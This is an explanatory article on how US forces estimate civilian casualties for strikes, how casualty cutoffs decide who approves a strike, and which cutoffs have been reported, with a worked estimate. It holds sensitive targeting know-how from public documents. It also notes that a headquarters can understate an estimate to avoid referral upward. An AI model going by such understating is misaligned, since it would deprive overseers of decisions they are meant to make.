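# Civilian casualty estimates and approval authority for lethal military strikes

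## Who approves a lethal strike, and why expected civilian deaths matter

Before an airstrike or missile launch near civilians, US forces and some of their allies predict how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. This casualty estimate helps determine who has approval authority, the right to order the strike. A fairly junior officer can approve a strike with a low estimate, but a strike with a high estimate needs approval from a general or, in some cases, the Secretary of Defense or the President.

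### One strike, from nomination to approval

An invented example shows who does what. Its steps come mostly from two US documents. The first is *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing by the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officer. The second is *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all US forces.

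An intelligence analyst at an air headquarters has watched a two-storey house for a week. Enemy officers arrive most evenings, and antennas have gone up on the roof. She concludes that the house has become a command post and nominates it as a target. Analysts at other intelligence agencies check whether it is the right building, what goes on inside, what stands next to it, and whether losing it would matter to the enemy. They also ask whether a bomb would destroy a source of intelligence worth more than the house. They then hold an advisory vote on the target.

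A military lawyer (a judge advocate, in US usage) reads the file and advises on whether the house is a lawful target and whether the orders for this campaign allow an attack on it, but does not approve the strike.

A weapons planner at the same headquarters picks a bomb, a fuse and a point of impact. A family lives next door, so the planner switches to a smaller bomb and delays the fuse so that it explodes inside the targeted house, where the walls absorb part of the blast. The neighbours are still too close, so the planner's team looks at who is usually home at that hour, which targeting staff call the pattern of life, and estimates two civilian casualties.

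The file now reaches the colonel who runs the targeting team. The Joint Staff summarized its procedure in five questions, and the colonel must answer the last: is the civilian harm excessive for the military gain, and does he need to "elevate this decision to the next level of command"? He thinks the harm is not excessive, but his orders let him approve only strikes with an estimate of zero, so he sends the file to a one-star general. Her staff brief her, she approves, and the headquarters passes her approval to the aircrew.

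The numbers are realistic. Veterans of military operations, writing in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, give an example in which the civilian casualty estimate is two and orders require approval from a one-star commander instead of the lower-ranking targeting team.

### What the law asks of the general

Distinction, precautions and proportionality are the rules of the law of war that matter most here.

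Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An ordinary house is a civilian object, but it can lose its protection when the enemy turns it into a command post, an example from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. According to the same manual, an air force violates distinction if it bombs a residential area merely because enemy troops may be somewhere in it, even if it uses guided bombs. To guard against mistakes, US forces require positive identification before they attack, which the Joint Staff defines as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target.

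The rule on precautions covers how the attack takes place. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017), an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm. Attackers must also give warning where circumstances permit. What is feasible depends partly on competing military needs. A headquarters might send a second drone to look for passers-by at the moment of attack, but it may keep that drone elsewhere if another operation needs it more. A warning makes little sense when the target is a person who would hear it and flee.

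Some civilians may remain in danger even after the attacker takes every precaution. The rule of proportionality then bars the attack if the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) examines this standard wording. The Air Force manual gives the example of an armoured vehicle at a school. The vehicle is a lawful target wherever the enemy parks it, but the commander must weigh the likely harm to the people and the building against the value of destroying the vehicle, and should choose a weapon with that harm in mind.

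Civilian deaths in war can be lawful, but according to the ICRC, only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

Proportionality concerns what a commander foresaw, or should have foreseen, before the attack. The actual death toll counts only as evidence of whether that expectation was reasonable. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre that publishes on international law, describes the test as the good-faith judgement of a reasonable military commander with the information reasonably available at the time. The U.S. Department of Defense used similar terms when it announced an update of its Law of War Manual. If eleven people die next door instead of two because relatives had arrived an hour earlier, and nobody could have known, the general has broken no rule. If she had ignored a report about the relatives, she might have broken one even if the bomb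 failed to explode.

Much therefore depends on the forecast of civilian deaths, but the law doesn't specify how many would be too many for a given target, such as a command post. The veterans in Just Security call the judgement highly subjective because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which are different in kind and each hard to measure. For that reason, they consider precautions the more protective rule in practice.

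A casualty cutoff is the estimate of civilian deaths above which a commander must refer a strike upward. It is much easier to apply than the legal test, because an officer only has to compare two numbers. But it determines only who must judge whether the strike is lawful. An attack below the cutoff can be unlawful if the target is trivial, and an attack well above it can be lawful if the target matters enough.

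### Rules of engagement, delegation, and limits stricter than the law

Cutoffs are part of the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, against whom and on whose approval a force may use weapons. US forces have standing rules for all operations, with additional rules for each region and for particular campaigns. These rules may be stricter than the law of war but never looser, as the U.S. Air Force explains, so a crew that obeys them should also be obeying the law.

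Who must approve a strike depends on the type of target as well as the casualty estimate. A strike on a power grid that supplies both an enemy air base and a city may need a more senior approver because of how losing the grid would affect the city. In a coalition, the nationality of the aircraft can also matter. When the Joint Staff wrote its briefing in 2009, US aircraft over Afghanistan followed US rules and all other aircraft followed different ones, so switching aircraft could change who had to approve a strike.

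Approval authority starts at the top of the chain of command, and commanders delegate it to lower ranks by order. For instance, once the overall commander has approved a day's planned missions, the air commander gives the crews who will fly them authority to engage the targets. No general can read the file on every strike in a large air campaign, so some delegation is unavoidable. A cutoff based on expected civilian deaths lets the general delegate approval of most strikes but keep it for those expected to kill the most civilians.

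Commanders usually justify limits stricter than the law requires by arguing that civilian deaths lose wars. General Stanley McChrystal, who led US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a directive in July 2009 that told leaders to limit air support against residential compounds, even in cases where the law might have allowed it. ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) recounts his reasoning, which he calls "insurgent math", that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. The ratio is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but officials whom ProPublica interviewed made the same point in general terms and added that civilian deaths make it harder to gather intelligence. The Obama administration set a much stricter limit in 2013, when it required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones would kill or injure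 no civilians, although proportionality would have permitted some.

Critics reply that the law and the ordinary targeting procedure already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders slow or timid. The veterans in Just Security raise a problem that seems harder. They say the procedures they describe developed mainly in wars against insurgents, and many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength because of the number and pace of strikes and the enemy's ability to spoil the information used for estimates. Commanders who need a superior's approval must also be able to reach that superior. The Air Force expects to lose that contact in a major war and wants its people trained to carry on "when isolated from higher-level decision makers".

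Limits of this kind are policy, so a government can withdraw them. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told ProPublica that President Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authorization for lethal force. The administration also dismantled most of a Pentagon programme, with about 200 staff, that worked to reduce civilian harm. Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the programme, and Rose and Allam reported in August that it might be partly restored (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, 2026). The Pentagon has acknowledged more than 150 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, not counting strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). That figure doesn't isolate the effect of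 the lower approval level, because the number of strikes rose steeply over the same period and would have increased deaths under the old rules too.

### Strikes with days to plan and strikes with minutes

The strike on the command post in the example was deliberate, meaning that planners prepared it in advance with time for full analysis. U.S. air planners usually begin 72 to 96 hours ahead and put the planned strikes into a daily schedule of missions. A dynamic strike hits a target that appears or moves too late for the schedule, and the staff may have only minutes to decide. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate strikes with buildings and dynamic strikes with vehicles. A building that analysts have watched for months can suddenly become a dynamic target if someone the military is targeting walks into it.

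The law of war and the rules of engagement govern both kinds. The Air Force says they differ in timing, not substance, and suggests that staff save time by doing the steps simultaneously. An analyst with three days can learn when the neighbours are at home, but one with ten minutes may have only a single video feed. When there is no time for the full estimate, pilots, drone operators or the specialists who direct aircraft from the ground make a quick version, known as a field estimate. The veterans in Just Security concede that civilians are always at greatest risk when time is short.

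Self-defence has its own rules because a patrol under fire cannot wait for a general's approval and usually has little trouble identifying its attackers. The standing US rules of engagement give guidance on an inherent right of self-defence, which applies whatever limits a particular campaign adds. Those limits often make an exception for it. McChrystal's directive, for example, prohibited force against mosques except in self-defence. Troops may override the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools and other protected places, only in narrow circumstances, such as defending themselves or friendly forces in a fight already under way.

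Sometimes the patrol can withdraw, which makes a strike unnecessary, but a unit pinned down by enemy fire does not have that choice. The law of war, including proportionality, still applies to what the unit does next, but the requirement to ask a senior officer may not. Whether an officer describes a strike as self-defence can therefore determine whether it needs senior approval.

### The same problem in organizations run by AI

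If AI systems did most of the planning in an organization, military or civilian, they would make far more decisions than people could review, and somebody would have to choose which ones go to a human. Expected harm is an obvious criterion, and armed forces have years of experience applying it to decisions about killing.

Military practice is already moving closer to the hypothetical case. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and has developed an AI assistant to speed up that work. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and protections against civilian harm.

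However, a threshold on predicted harm can be a problem when the headquarters that nominates the target also produces the estimate, as in the example, which involves no AI. If its planners had written zero instead of two, the colonel could have approved the strike himself, without the general learning about the family next door.

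## How US planners estimate civilian casualties, step by step

In the command post example, the planner's team expected two civilian casualties next door. US forces make such estimates using a procedure called collateral damage estimation (CDE). The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015) describes the procedure in enough detail for a reader to work through an estimate by hand.

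That edition is no longer in force. Defense Daily describes the next one, version C, as classified, and version D replaced it in May 2021. None of version D appears to be public, so today's analysts may do some things differently. Defense Daily also reported that the Pentagon removed the casualty cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, so the comparison with a cutoff at the end of the procedure reflects 2015 practice.

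### Five questions and a line on a map

Before any attack, someone must answer five questions, which the Joint Chiefs word roughly like this:

1. Has anyone established positive identification of the target?
2. Are there civilians, civilian buildings, human shields or serious environmental dangers within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
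4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is the harm excessive for the military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a more senior commander to decide?

Other people are mainly responsible for identifying the target. The collateral damage estimation (CDE) analyst confirms that they have done so and stops if they have not, because an estimate for the wrong building is worthless. According to the Joint Chiefs, misidentification causes most incidents of collateral damage. The analyst then works through up to five stages, called CDE levels, and normally stops at the first one that gives a "low" result.

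At each of the first four levels, the analyst looks up the collateral effects radius, the distance beyond which the risk to civilians or buildings stays under a set limit. The analyst then draws that distance around the target on an image, making a circle around a single point of impact or an enlarged outline around a whole building. The ground inside the line is the collateral hazard area. If it contains nothing civilian, the result is low, and the procedure supports a strike with the weapons that level allows. Otherwise the result is high, and the analyst moves on to the next level rather than ruling out the strike. The narrower choice of weapons at the next level usually brings a smaller radius.

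The radius has to allow for a bomb that lands off its mark. Weapons specialists therefore combine the reach of the warhead's effects with a margin for error. The bomb may miss its aimpoint, and the coordinates of the target may be slightly wrong. For each error the specialists take the distance that covers 90% of cases, then combine the two distances:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

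If the delivery error is 3 metres and the location error is 4 metres (both figures are invented), the total error is 5 metres rather than 7, because the two errors will rarely be at their worst in the same direction.

The specialists get their radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and round them up. They publish the tables on a secret military network, so outsiders can follow the method but can't draw a real hazard area.

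At levels 1 to 3, anyone outside the radius must have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, meaning one that incapacitates them and needs treatment at a medical facility. The calculation assumes a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. People can therefore still be at risk when the result is low. Someone just outside the radius could have almost a 10% chance of a serious wound if the bomb missed towards them by the full margin, though on most strikes it should land closer to its aimpoint and the danger should be smaller.

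At level 4, the limit on damage to civilian buildings is 1%, but the Joint Chiefs' instruction words it in two ways. In one passage, blast must cause less than 1% "fractional structural damage" to a civilian building. In another, the probability of such damage must be less than 1%. A building certain to lose half a percent of its structure would meet the first limit but fail the second. The instruction does not specify which limit the tables use.

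### Levels 1 to 4: a smaller area in return for a narrower choice of weapon

**Level 1** is "the most important and complex step", according to the Joint Chiefs. The analyst confirms the target's identification, marks its outline on an image, and checks that the rules of engagement permit an attack on it. The analyst then applies the largest of the hazard areas, which uses a single radius long enough for almost every conventional weapon the United States owns.

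The analyst lists everything civilian inside that area. Even small, simple buildings count unless they are clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house without a roof. If the newest image is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk that someone has built houses there since.

If the area is empty, the target is rated "CDE 1 low" and the crew can use nearly any conventional weapon in any way they choose. An isolated ammunition dump in a desert might qualify.

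Some targets need a casualty estimate even when the land around them is empty. These include dual-use buildings, which serve both civilians and the military or have civilian staff. A telephone exchange that carries army traffic would probably qualify. The analyst must count everyone inside as a civilian unless intelligence is more specific. A strike on a refinery or a pesticide plant can release a toxic cloud, so the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, models the cloud, and the casualties it would cause go into the total. The enemy may also have placed human shields at the target. The analyst counts those who are there unwillingly or unknowingly, as well as anyone whose reason for being there is unknown.

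**Level 2** applies only to precision-guided munitions, which home in on a target or reference point. The analyst replaces the radius for all weapons with either the radius for guided weapons with a single warhead or the one for guided cluster weapons, which scatter many small bombs. Each is the largest radius in its class, so nobody has to choose a particular weapon yet.

The result also depends on where the analyst measures from. Early in planning, before anyone has chosen aimpoints, the analyst measures from the outline of the whole target. If the resulting area includes a neighbour's house, the analyst can measure again from each aimpoint. A bomb aimed at the middle of a large compound may leave the house outside the area, even though one aimed at the compound's edge would not. For a target with several aimpoints, the worst result applies to the whole target. If the result at level 2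 is low, the crew may use only guided weapons of the chosen class. Analysts considering unguided bombs or artillery skip this level.

**Level 3** requires a decision on the warhead and its fuse. A warhead that explodes on the surface or in the air throws out metal fragments, and the tables list a radius for them. Many guided warheads have a second radius for use with a delayed fuse, which lets the warhead enter the ground or a solid building before it explodes. Earth or walls then absorb the fragments, and the main danger to people nearby is flying soil and rubble. If the result is low, the crew must use that warhead or one with a smaller radius, and must also delay the fuse if the analyst relied on the second radius. For unguided bombs, the result also specifies the type of aircraft and, if the crew will drop several, includes a recommended direction of approach.

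If the level 3 area includes a place where civilians are in the open, such as a market, park or stadium, the analyst has to go to level 5 and count people, because level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors. The same applies to tents, because canvas does not stop fragments.

**Level 4** deals with civilians indoors. Walls protect them from many of the fragments, so the main danger is being hit by debris when the blast damages the building. The radius now depends on how the civilian building is made. The analyst matches it to a type in the table or, if that isn't possible, uses an average value for "unknown". Guided and unguided bombs must explode underground or inside the target, with a few exceptions. A low result permits one specific warhead (or one with a smaller radius) with a delayed fuse. Cluster weapons are not allowed, and the Joint Chiefs strongly discourage unguided bombs and artillery.

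Suppose a brick house stands 30 metres from the target and a mud-walled house 40 metres from it. The analyst may work from the nearest building, work from the weakest, or assess each separately. Using the weakest is the cautious choice and can produce a higher casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs want the method that best reflects the situation, and tell analysts to apply it consistently and explain their assumptions to the commander. Two competent analysts could still produce different estimates for the same strike.

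Each further step limits the attacker's options. A crew can attack a "CDE 1 low" target with whatever the aircraft is carrying, but a "CDE 4 low" target requires one type of bomb with one fuse setting, and the bomb may do less damage to the target when it explodes underground. For this reason the Joint Chiefs ask commanders to balance the danger to civilians against the danger to their own forces and the chance that the mission will fail.

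### Fuses, headings and aimpoints

The planner in the command-post example chose a smaller bomb and delayed its fuse. Besides the choice of weapon, the Joint Chiefs authorize five techniques to reduce harm, and each has limits.

A delayed fuse greatly reduces the danger from fragments, and the smaller radii in the level 3 and level 4 tables already include this reduction. But it also causes the bomb to blast out a crater, throwing debris into the surrounding area.

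The opposite approach is to burst the warhead in the air. This reduces blast damage to buildings but spreads fragments more efficiently over anyone outdoors. Planners prefer it for artillery at level 4 because shells scatter, and an air burst makes a stray shell less likely to come through a roof and explode among people sheltering inside.

The direction of attack also matters because, in tests, most of the lethal effects went forward along the bomb's line of travel. An analyst may therefore recommend an approach that runs parallel to the nearby houses and away from them. The recommendation should give the pilot a range of headings at least 30 degrees wide. If that range leads past an air-defence battery, the pilot may be unable to use it, and the headquarters must then choose between ignoring the recommendation, planning a different attack and giving up the mission. Since 2015, recommended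 headings for guided bombs have generally been optional.

Shielding means that something solid, such as another building or thick vegetation, stands between the explosion and the civilians. Analysts can calculate its effect with approved software or judge it themselves. If they consider a building shielded, they exclude it from the casualty estimate completely.

Planners can also move the aimpoint, for instance to the far end of the command post, so that the radius no longer reaches the house next door. This sometimes allows a larger bomb. If they move the aimpoint too far, the enemy's radio room may survive. Analysts should consider this option after level 4 has failed and before they start counting people.

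Commanders may experiment with other techniques, but an estimate cannot rest on those alone. The Joint Chiefs also require staff to tell the commander about each technique's assumptions, errors and uncertainties, and the quality of the information.

### Level 5: counting people

If the analyst can't get a low result from distances, the next step is to estimate the number of casualties, both deaths and injuries. The instruction's glossary counts the injured as casualties, and in 2009 the Joint Staff described the question as how many people the attack would injure or kill. An estimate of two could mean that two people living nearby would be killed or that two would be injured.

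For each civilian building or outdoor place inside the radius, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

To find the **affected area**, analysts multiply the building's length, width and number of floors by the share of the building inside the radius, which they estimate to the nearest 5%.

**Population density** is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. Each type of place has separate figures for day, night and special events, such as a religious service or a football match. The table covers more than two dozen types, from village houses to racetracks, but all the figures are blank in the public copy.

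Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, supports the regional commands with these tables. *Human Geography*, the laboratory's short account of its population work, describes the figures as probability estimates for different kinds of building around the world. The laboratory's researchers seldom find published densities, so they calculate them from other facts. Suppose a museum is open for 2,400 hours a year and has 240,000 visitors, who each stay for two hours. On average, it has 200 visitors inside while it is open (240,000 × 2 ÷ 2,400). If the museum covers 100,000 square feet, the density is 2 visitors per 1,000 square feet, not counting staff.

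Such a calculation gives a range, because both the visitor count and the length of a visit are uncertain. The military worksheet has space for only one figure for each time of day, so the result does not show that range. The Joint Chiefs describe the densities in their table as standard maximums for each activity, which should raise the estimate for an ordinary hour.

A commander with better information can use it in place of the table. For example, if a drone crew has watched the neighbours for a week and seen only three people come and go, the analyst can base the estimate on that pattern of life. The refined estimate is valid only while the surveillance and positive identification continue.

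The **casualty factor** is the share of people in the affected area whom the attack is likely to kill or injure. It is either 1.0 or 0.25. To decide which applies, the analyst draws a second line at half the radius. A civilian building with any part inside that line gets 1.0, so the estimate counts everyone in its affected area as a casualty. A building that only the outer ring touches gets 0.25, or one person in four. Outdoor places anywhere within the radius get 1.0, as does the part of a dual-use target that the radius covers.

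The analyst adds up the casualty estimates for the buildings separately for day, night and special events. The analyst then adds any human shields and any casualties from toxic clouds or floods, and rounds up to the next whole person.

Next, the analyst compares each total with the casualty cutoff. A total at or below the cutoff is low. If only one total is low, the target is "CDE 5 low" with a restriction on timing, such as "day attack only". If every total exceeds the cutoff, the target is "CDE 5 high", and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated it. CDE 5 is the only level at which the final result can be high.

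"CDE 5 low" covers a wide range of situations. A civilian power line that the analyst cannot keep outside the radius can put a target in that category, even if nobody lives nearby. An apartment block with an estimate of fifteen casualties can also do so if the cutoff is fifteen. The Joint Chiefs warn that commanders accept a significant risk of civilian harm whenever they attack a level 5 target, even one with a low result.

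### A worked example

Suppose a house and a shop stand near an enemy command post. Part of the house lies within the inner line. The shop is further away, and only the outer ring touches it. The densities in this example are invented because the public table is blank.

| | House | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 40 × 50 ft × 2 floors = 4,000 sq ft | 60 × 50 ft × 1 floor = 3,000 sq ft |
| Share inside the radius | 50% | 40% |
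| Affected area | 2,000 sq ft | 1,200 sq ft |
| Density by day | 2 | 10 |
| Density by night | 5 | 0 |
| Casualty factor | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Casualties by day | 2 × 2 × 1.0 = 4 | 1.2 × 10 × 0.25 = 3 |
| Casualties by night | 2 × 5 × 1.0 = 10 | 1.2 × 0 × 0.25 = 0 |

The total is 7 by day and 10 by night. The shop is full in the daytime, but the family sleeps at home, closer to the explosion.

If the cutoff is 8, only the day figure passes, so the result is "CDE 5 low, day attack only". If the cutoff is 6, both figures exceed it and the result is high.

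Small judgements can change these results. If the true density of the house at night is 4, not 5, the night total falls to 8, which equals the first cutoff, so the crew may attack at any hour. Or the planner might move the aimpoint a few metres, so that the house lies just outside the inner line while the affected shares stay about the same. The casualty factor for the house then drops from 1.0 to 0.25. The house adds 1 casualty by day and 2.5 by night, and the totals, rounded up, become 4 by day and 3 by night. A strike that was high under the cutoff of 6 is now low at any hour.

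The family is probably somewhat safer with the bomb further away, but their risk doesn't suddenly fall by three quarters at a single boundary. The estimate does because the method has only two casualty factors. A finer scale would avoid the sudden drop but would be somewhat slower to use. The Joint Chiefs wanted a simple, repeatable method that analysts could use with or without software.

### What the estimate leaves out

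The Joint Chiefs tell staff never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and they list what it omits.

Analysts assume that the weapon will work and that the pilot will use the planned method of attack. The radius includes a margin for error that covers ordinary misses, but not a bomb that loses its guidance and lands in the next street.

They also leave out people whose presence they can't predict, such as pedestrians, passing drivers or a father who comes home early. The analyst does have to count a crowd if intelligence shows that it will gather at a known time, such as for a parade or a football match. Leaving out passersby matters most on a busy street, where someone will almost certainly be passing even though nobody can say who.

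The estimate also leaves out secondary explosions. If the command post has ammunition in its cellar, the ammunition may do more damage than the bomb. The Joint Chiefs consider such explosions too hard to predict consistently and ask commanders to keep the added danger in mind. The estimate is therefore incomplete for strikes on weapons stores and fuel tanks, which are common military targets.

This procedure requires no estimate for most direct-fire weapons, including tank guns, machine guns, and aircraft guns and rockets up to 105 millimetres. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger to civilians from these weapons comes from where the rounds land rather than the size of each explosion, so a radius around one explosion would be of little use. The legal rules still apply, but a helicopter crew that fires rockets at a house may have no casualty estimate to compare with a cutoff, while a jet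 crew that drops a bomb on the same house needs one.

The tables also assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat, open ground, the true radius can be significantly larger than the published one, and hard desert soil may change a bomb's effects. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody has properly measured the debris that blast creates, although observers in combat have found it to be a significant hazard.

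It is hard to tell from the method alone whether estimates will usually be too high or too low. Rounding up radii, using maximum densities and counting everyone near the explosion as a casualty all raise the estimates, while the omissions lower them. The error depends largely on the strike. A bomb on an isolated farmhouse with a well-known family may cause less harm than estimated, while a bomb on an arms depot beside a busy road could cause far more.

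The Joint Chiefs forbid using the method for live-fire training because its assumptions allow more risk than is acceptable in an exercise.

### Field estimates

These steps require trained people and recent images. Certified analysts make the formal estimates, usually in an operations centre. In 2009, the Joint Staff listed a 40-hour training course for these analysts, including four hours on casualty estimates and eight hours of practical exercises.

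Aircrew or ground observers who make a field estimate during a dynamic strike use the same ideas and tables, but typically report the result by voice over the radio. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" of estimation that can increase the risk.

The senior regional commander decides who may make field estimates. At least one person in the chain that approves the attack must be a certified analyst, though not necessarily the person looking at the target. The team should also record the estimate so others can review it later.

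Field teams usually aren't allowed to use level 4. The instruction gives no reason, but it is probably that level 4 depends on knowing what the neighbouring buildings are made of. The Joint Chiefs describe finding that out as slow work that needs a lot of intelligence. This restriction can make a field estimate stricter than a formal one. If a house lies inside the level 3 radius, an analyst at headquarters might identify it as reinforced concrete and get a low result from the level 4 table. A pilot overhead normally can't use that table, and would have to find a smaller weapon, wait for the target to move or ask for a formal estimate.

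Casualties are harder still to estimate when the target is a moving vehicle. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 500 metres during a bomb's 30-second fall, so the analyst has to estimate who will be near it at impact. One method is to draw the radius around each civilian building along the expected route instead of around the car. A strike would get a low result on the stretches of road outside those circles, so the crew tries to time the bomb to reach the car on one of them. The driver may speed up or turn off after the crew releases the bomb, so the analyst has to leave a margin, but the Joint Chiefs give no figure for its size.

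## The casualty cutoff and who must approve what exceeds it

In a 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the casualty cutoff as the estimate above which a regional command had to send a strike to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision, unless orders had delegated that decision. They classified strikes above the cutoff as "CDE 5 High".

### From an estimate to an approver

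That definition describes a single step up, from the regional command to Washington, but in practice there can be several. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News, for *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, that orders specify a number of expected civilian casualties and the level of commander who can approve a strike that reaches it.

Suppose the orders for a campaign let a colonel approve strikes with an estimate of 0 civilian casualties, a one-star general up to 5, and the four-star regional commander up to 15. A strike with an estimate of 4 goes to the one-star general, one with an estimate of 12 goes to the regional commander, and one with an estimate of 16 goes to the Secretary of Defense.

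Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily how he got approval when time was short. He was a deputy commander in the US-led task force that fought the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. When he expected a strike to exceed his cutoff, he asked for authority for 14 or 15 casualties. At first he asked Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the task force. MacFarland eventually told him to call U.S. Central Command, the regional headquarters for the Middle East, so Gersten sometimes woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, at night. Gersten said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

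If Gersten remembers correctly, none of those calls stopped a strike. They may still have had some effect, since Gersten presumably didn't wake a four-star general about strikes he would have struggled to defend. But Austin was relying on the judgement of the officer who wanted to attack, so his second opinion doesn't seem to have added much.

The President or the Secretary of Defense normally sets the cutoff in the rules of engagement for each operation. If they issue no guidance, the regional commander may set one. R. Scott Adams, a US Air Force lawyer, pointed out in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2017 that the cutoff is separate from the estimation method. It can therefore change between wars while analysts keep estimating casualties in the same way.

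Officials set the casualty cutoff without a formula, by weighing what they hope to gain against the likely reaction to civilian deaths. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer who now teaches law, told BuzzFeed News that neither the law nor military doctrine gives a figure for each kind of target. According to Adams, cutoffs are usually very low where a campaign depends on the support of the population.

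One war can also have several cutoffs at once. Special operations forces may have a different cutoff from the rest of the US force, and the cutoff may depend on the target. Gersten gave as examples a cutoff of 30 for Osama bin Laden and zero for a low-level commander.

A cutoff applies to each strike separately. The one-star general in the imaginary campaign could approve twenty strikes in a week without asking anyone, each with an estimate of 5, or 100 expected casualties in total. But she would have to refer a single strike with an estimate of 6. A superior who wanted to limit the total would need a different rule.

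The result also depends on whom the staff count. The cutoff covers noncombatants as well as civilians, and the Joint Chiefs count wounded fighters and prisoners as noncombatants. Adams objects to this with a hypothetical. A US bomber attacks an ISIS weapons store in Iraq but destroys only about a third of the building. A wounded fighter now lies beside it, unable to move. With a cutoff of zero, his presence means the Secretary of Defense must approve a second strike. The crew can't wait for an answer and flies home, and other fighters collect the weapons.

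Adams argues that wounded fighters should not count towards the cutoff, because the law forbids deliberate attacks on them but does not require an attacker to weigh incidental harm to them. He points out that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as updated in 2016, generally left military personnel out of the proportionality judgement but still required feasible precautions to protect the wounded.

### Strikes that go up even when the estimate is low

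Even a strike that kills nobody can flood a valley or start a crisis with a neighbouring country. The US military therefore sends such targets to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval, through a procedure called sensitive target approval and review.

Regional commanders label a target sensitive when they expect the harm to civilians, the political consequences or some other serious effect to exceed thresholds that the rules of engagement normally define. Every "CDE 5 High" target is sensitive by definition, but a target with a casualty estimate of zero can also be sensitive.

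In one of the Joint Chiefs' examples, a militia post stands close to an unfenced border. If the planner can't keep the weapon's effects on one side of the border, the target is sensitive even if nobody lives there. In other examples, a strike on a raised canal may need national approval because it could cause a flood, and a strike on a chemical plant may need it because it could release a toxic cloud. In both cases, the Joint Chiefs cite the risk of "expanding the effects of the conflict" as a reason to seek higher approval even when the casualty estimate is low.

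This review makes up for one weakness of the cutoff, that a casualty count leaves out most of what a government might regret. But someone has to notice the problem and apply the label. An analyst with an estimate of 6 and a cutoff of 5 has little room for interpretation, while whether a strike has "potential ensuing political consequences" is a matter of opinion unless the rules of engagement define the phrase closely.

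The Joint Chiefs also wrote that nobody should use the estimation method as the sole justification for delaying fire on a lawful military target.

### The cutoffs that have become public

Rules of engagement are usually secret, so most of the known cutoffs come from leaks, retired officers and officials who spoke anonymously. The most detailed account for the ISIS campaign is in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), in which six Defense Department officials described a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. A strike could put more civilians at risk if it would prevent ISIS fighters from doing greater harm. Forces News' *US Civilian Casualties*, which reported the same officials' account, added that the limit reached 10 civilians in several areas.

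| Date | Theatre | Reported cutoff | Who decided on strikes above it | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Iraq, invasion | 30 | Not stated | Leaked documents, according to BuzzFeed News; also Adams and Defense Daily |
| 2009 | Afghanistan | 1 | Secretary of Defense | Adams, citing the legal scholar Gregory McNeal |
| After the troop surge (dated 2010 by the source) | Iraq | 6 | Not stated | Unattributed report in BuzzFeed News |
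| March 2015 | Iraq, against ISIS | 0 | Secretary of Defense or President, according to Adams | **Official:** declassified US investigation, quoted by BuzzFeed News |
| 2015 | Special operations drone programme, against ISIS | "under 10" | Not stated | **Anonymous:** a soldier's remark, relayed by an intelligence official to BuzzFeed News |
| 2015–16 | Iraq and Syria, single strikes | 15, on request | Head of U.S. Central Command | Named retired officer, in Defense Daily |
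| Autumn 2015 to April 2016 | Iraq and Syria | Sliding scale, up to 10 in some areas | White House for the riskiest missions | **Anonymous:** six officials, in Military Times and Forces News |
| 2016 | Iraq | 5 | Not stated | **Anonymous:** officials, according to BuzzFeed News |

Only the limit of zero for March 2015 comes from a document that the US government chose to release. The document is an investigation report on a strike on a checkpoint near Hatra, in northern Iraq, and it gives the limit as "NCV = 0". The figure of 30 for the invasion of Iraq is also fairly reliable, because several sources give it.

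The figures for the ISIS campaign seem contradictory. Defense Daily put the cutoff at zero for most targets until the end of 2016, while anonymous officials described limits of 5 and 10 several months earlier. Both accounts can be true if zero was the ordinary limit and commanders had more latitude in certain areas or against certain targets. Gersten's requests for 15 fit that reading. Alternatively, some of the officials may have been wrong or may have been describing different parts of the force.

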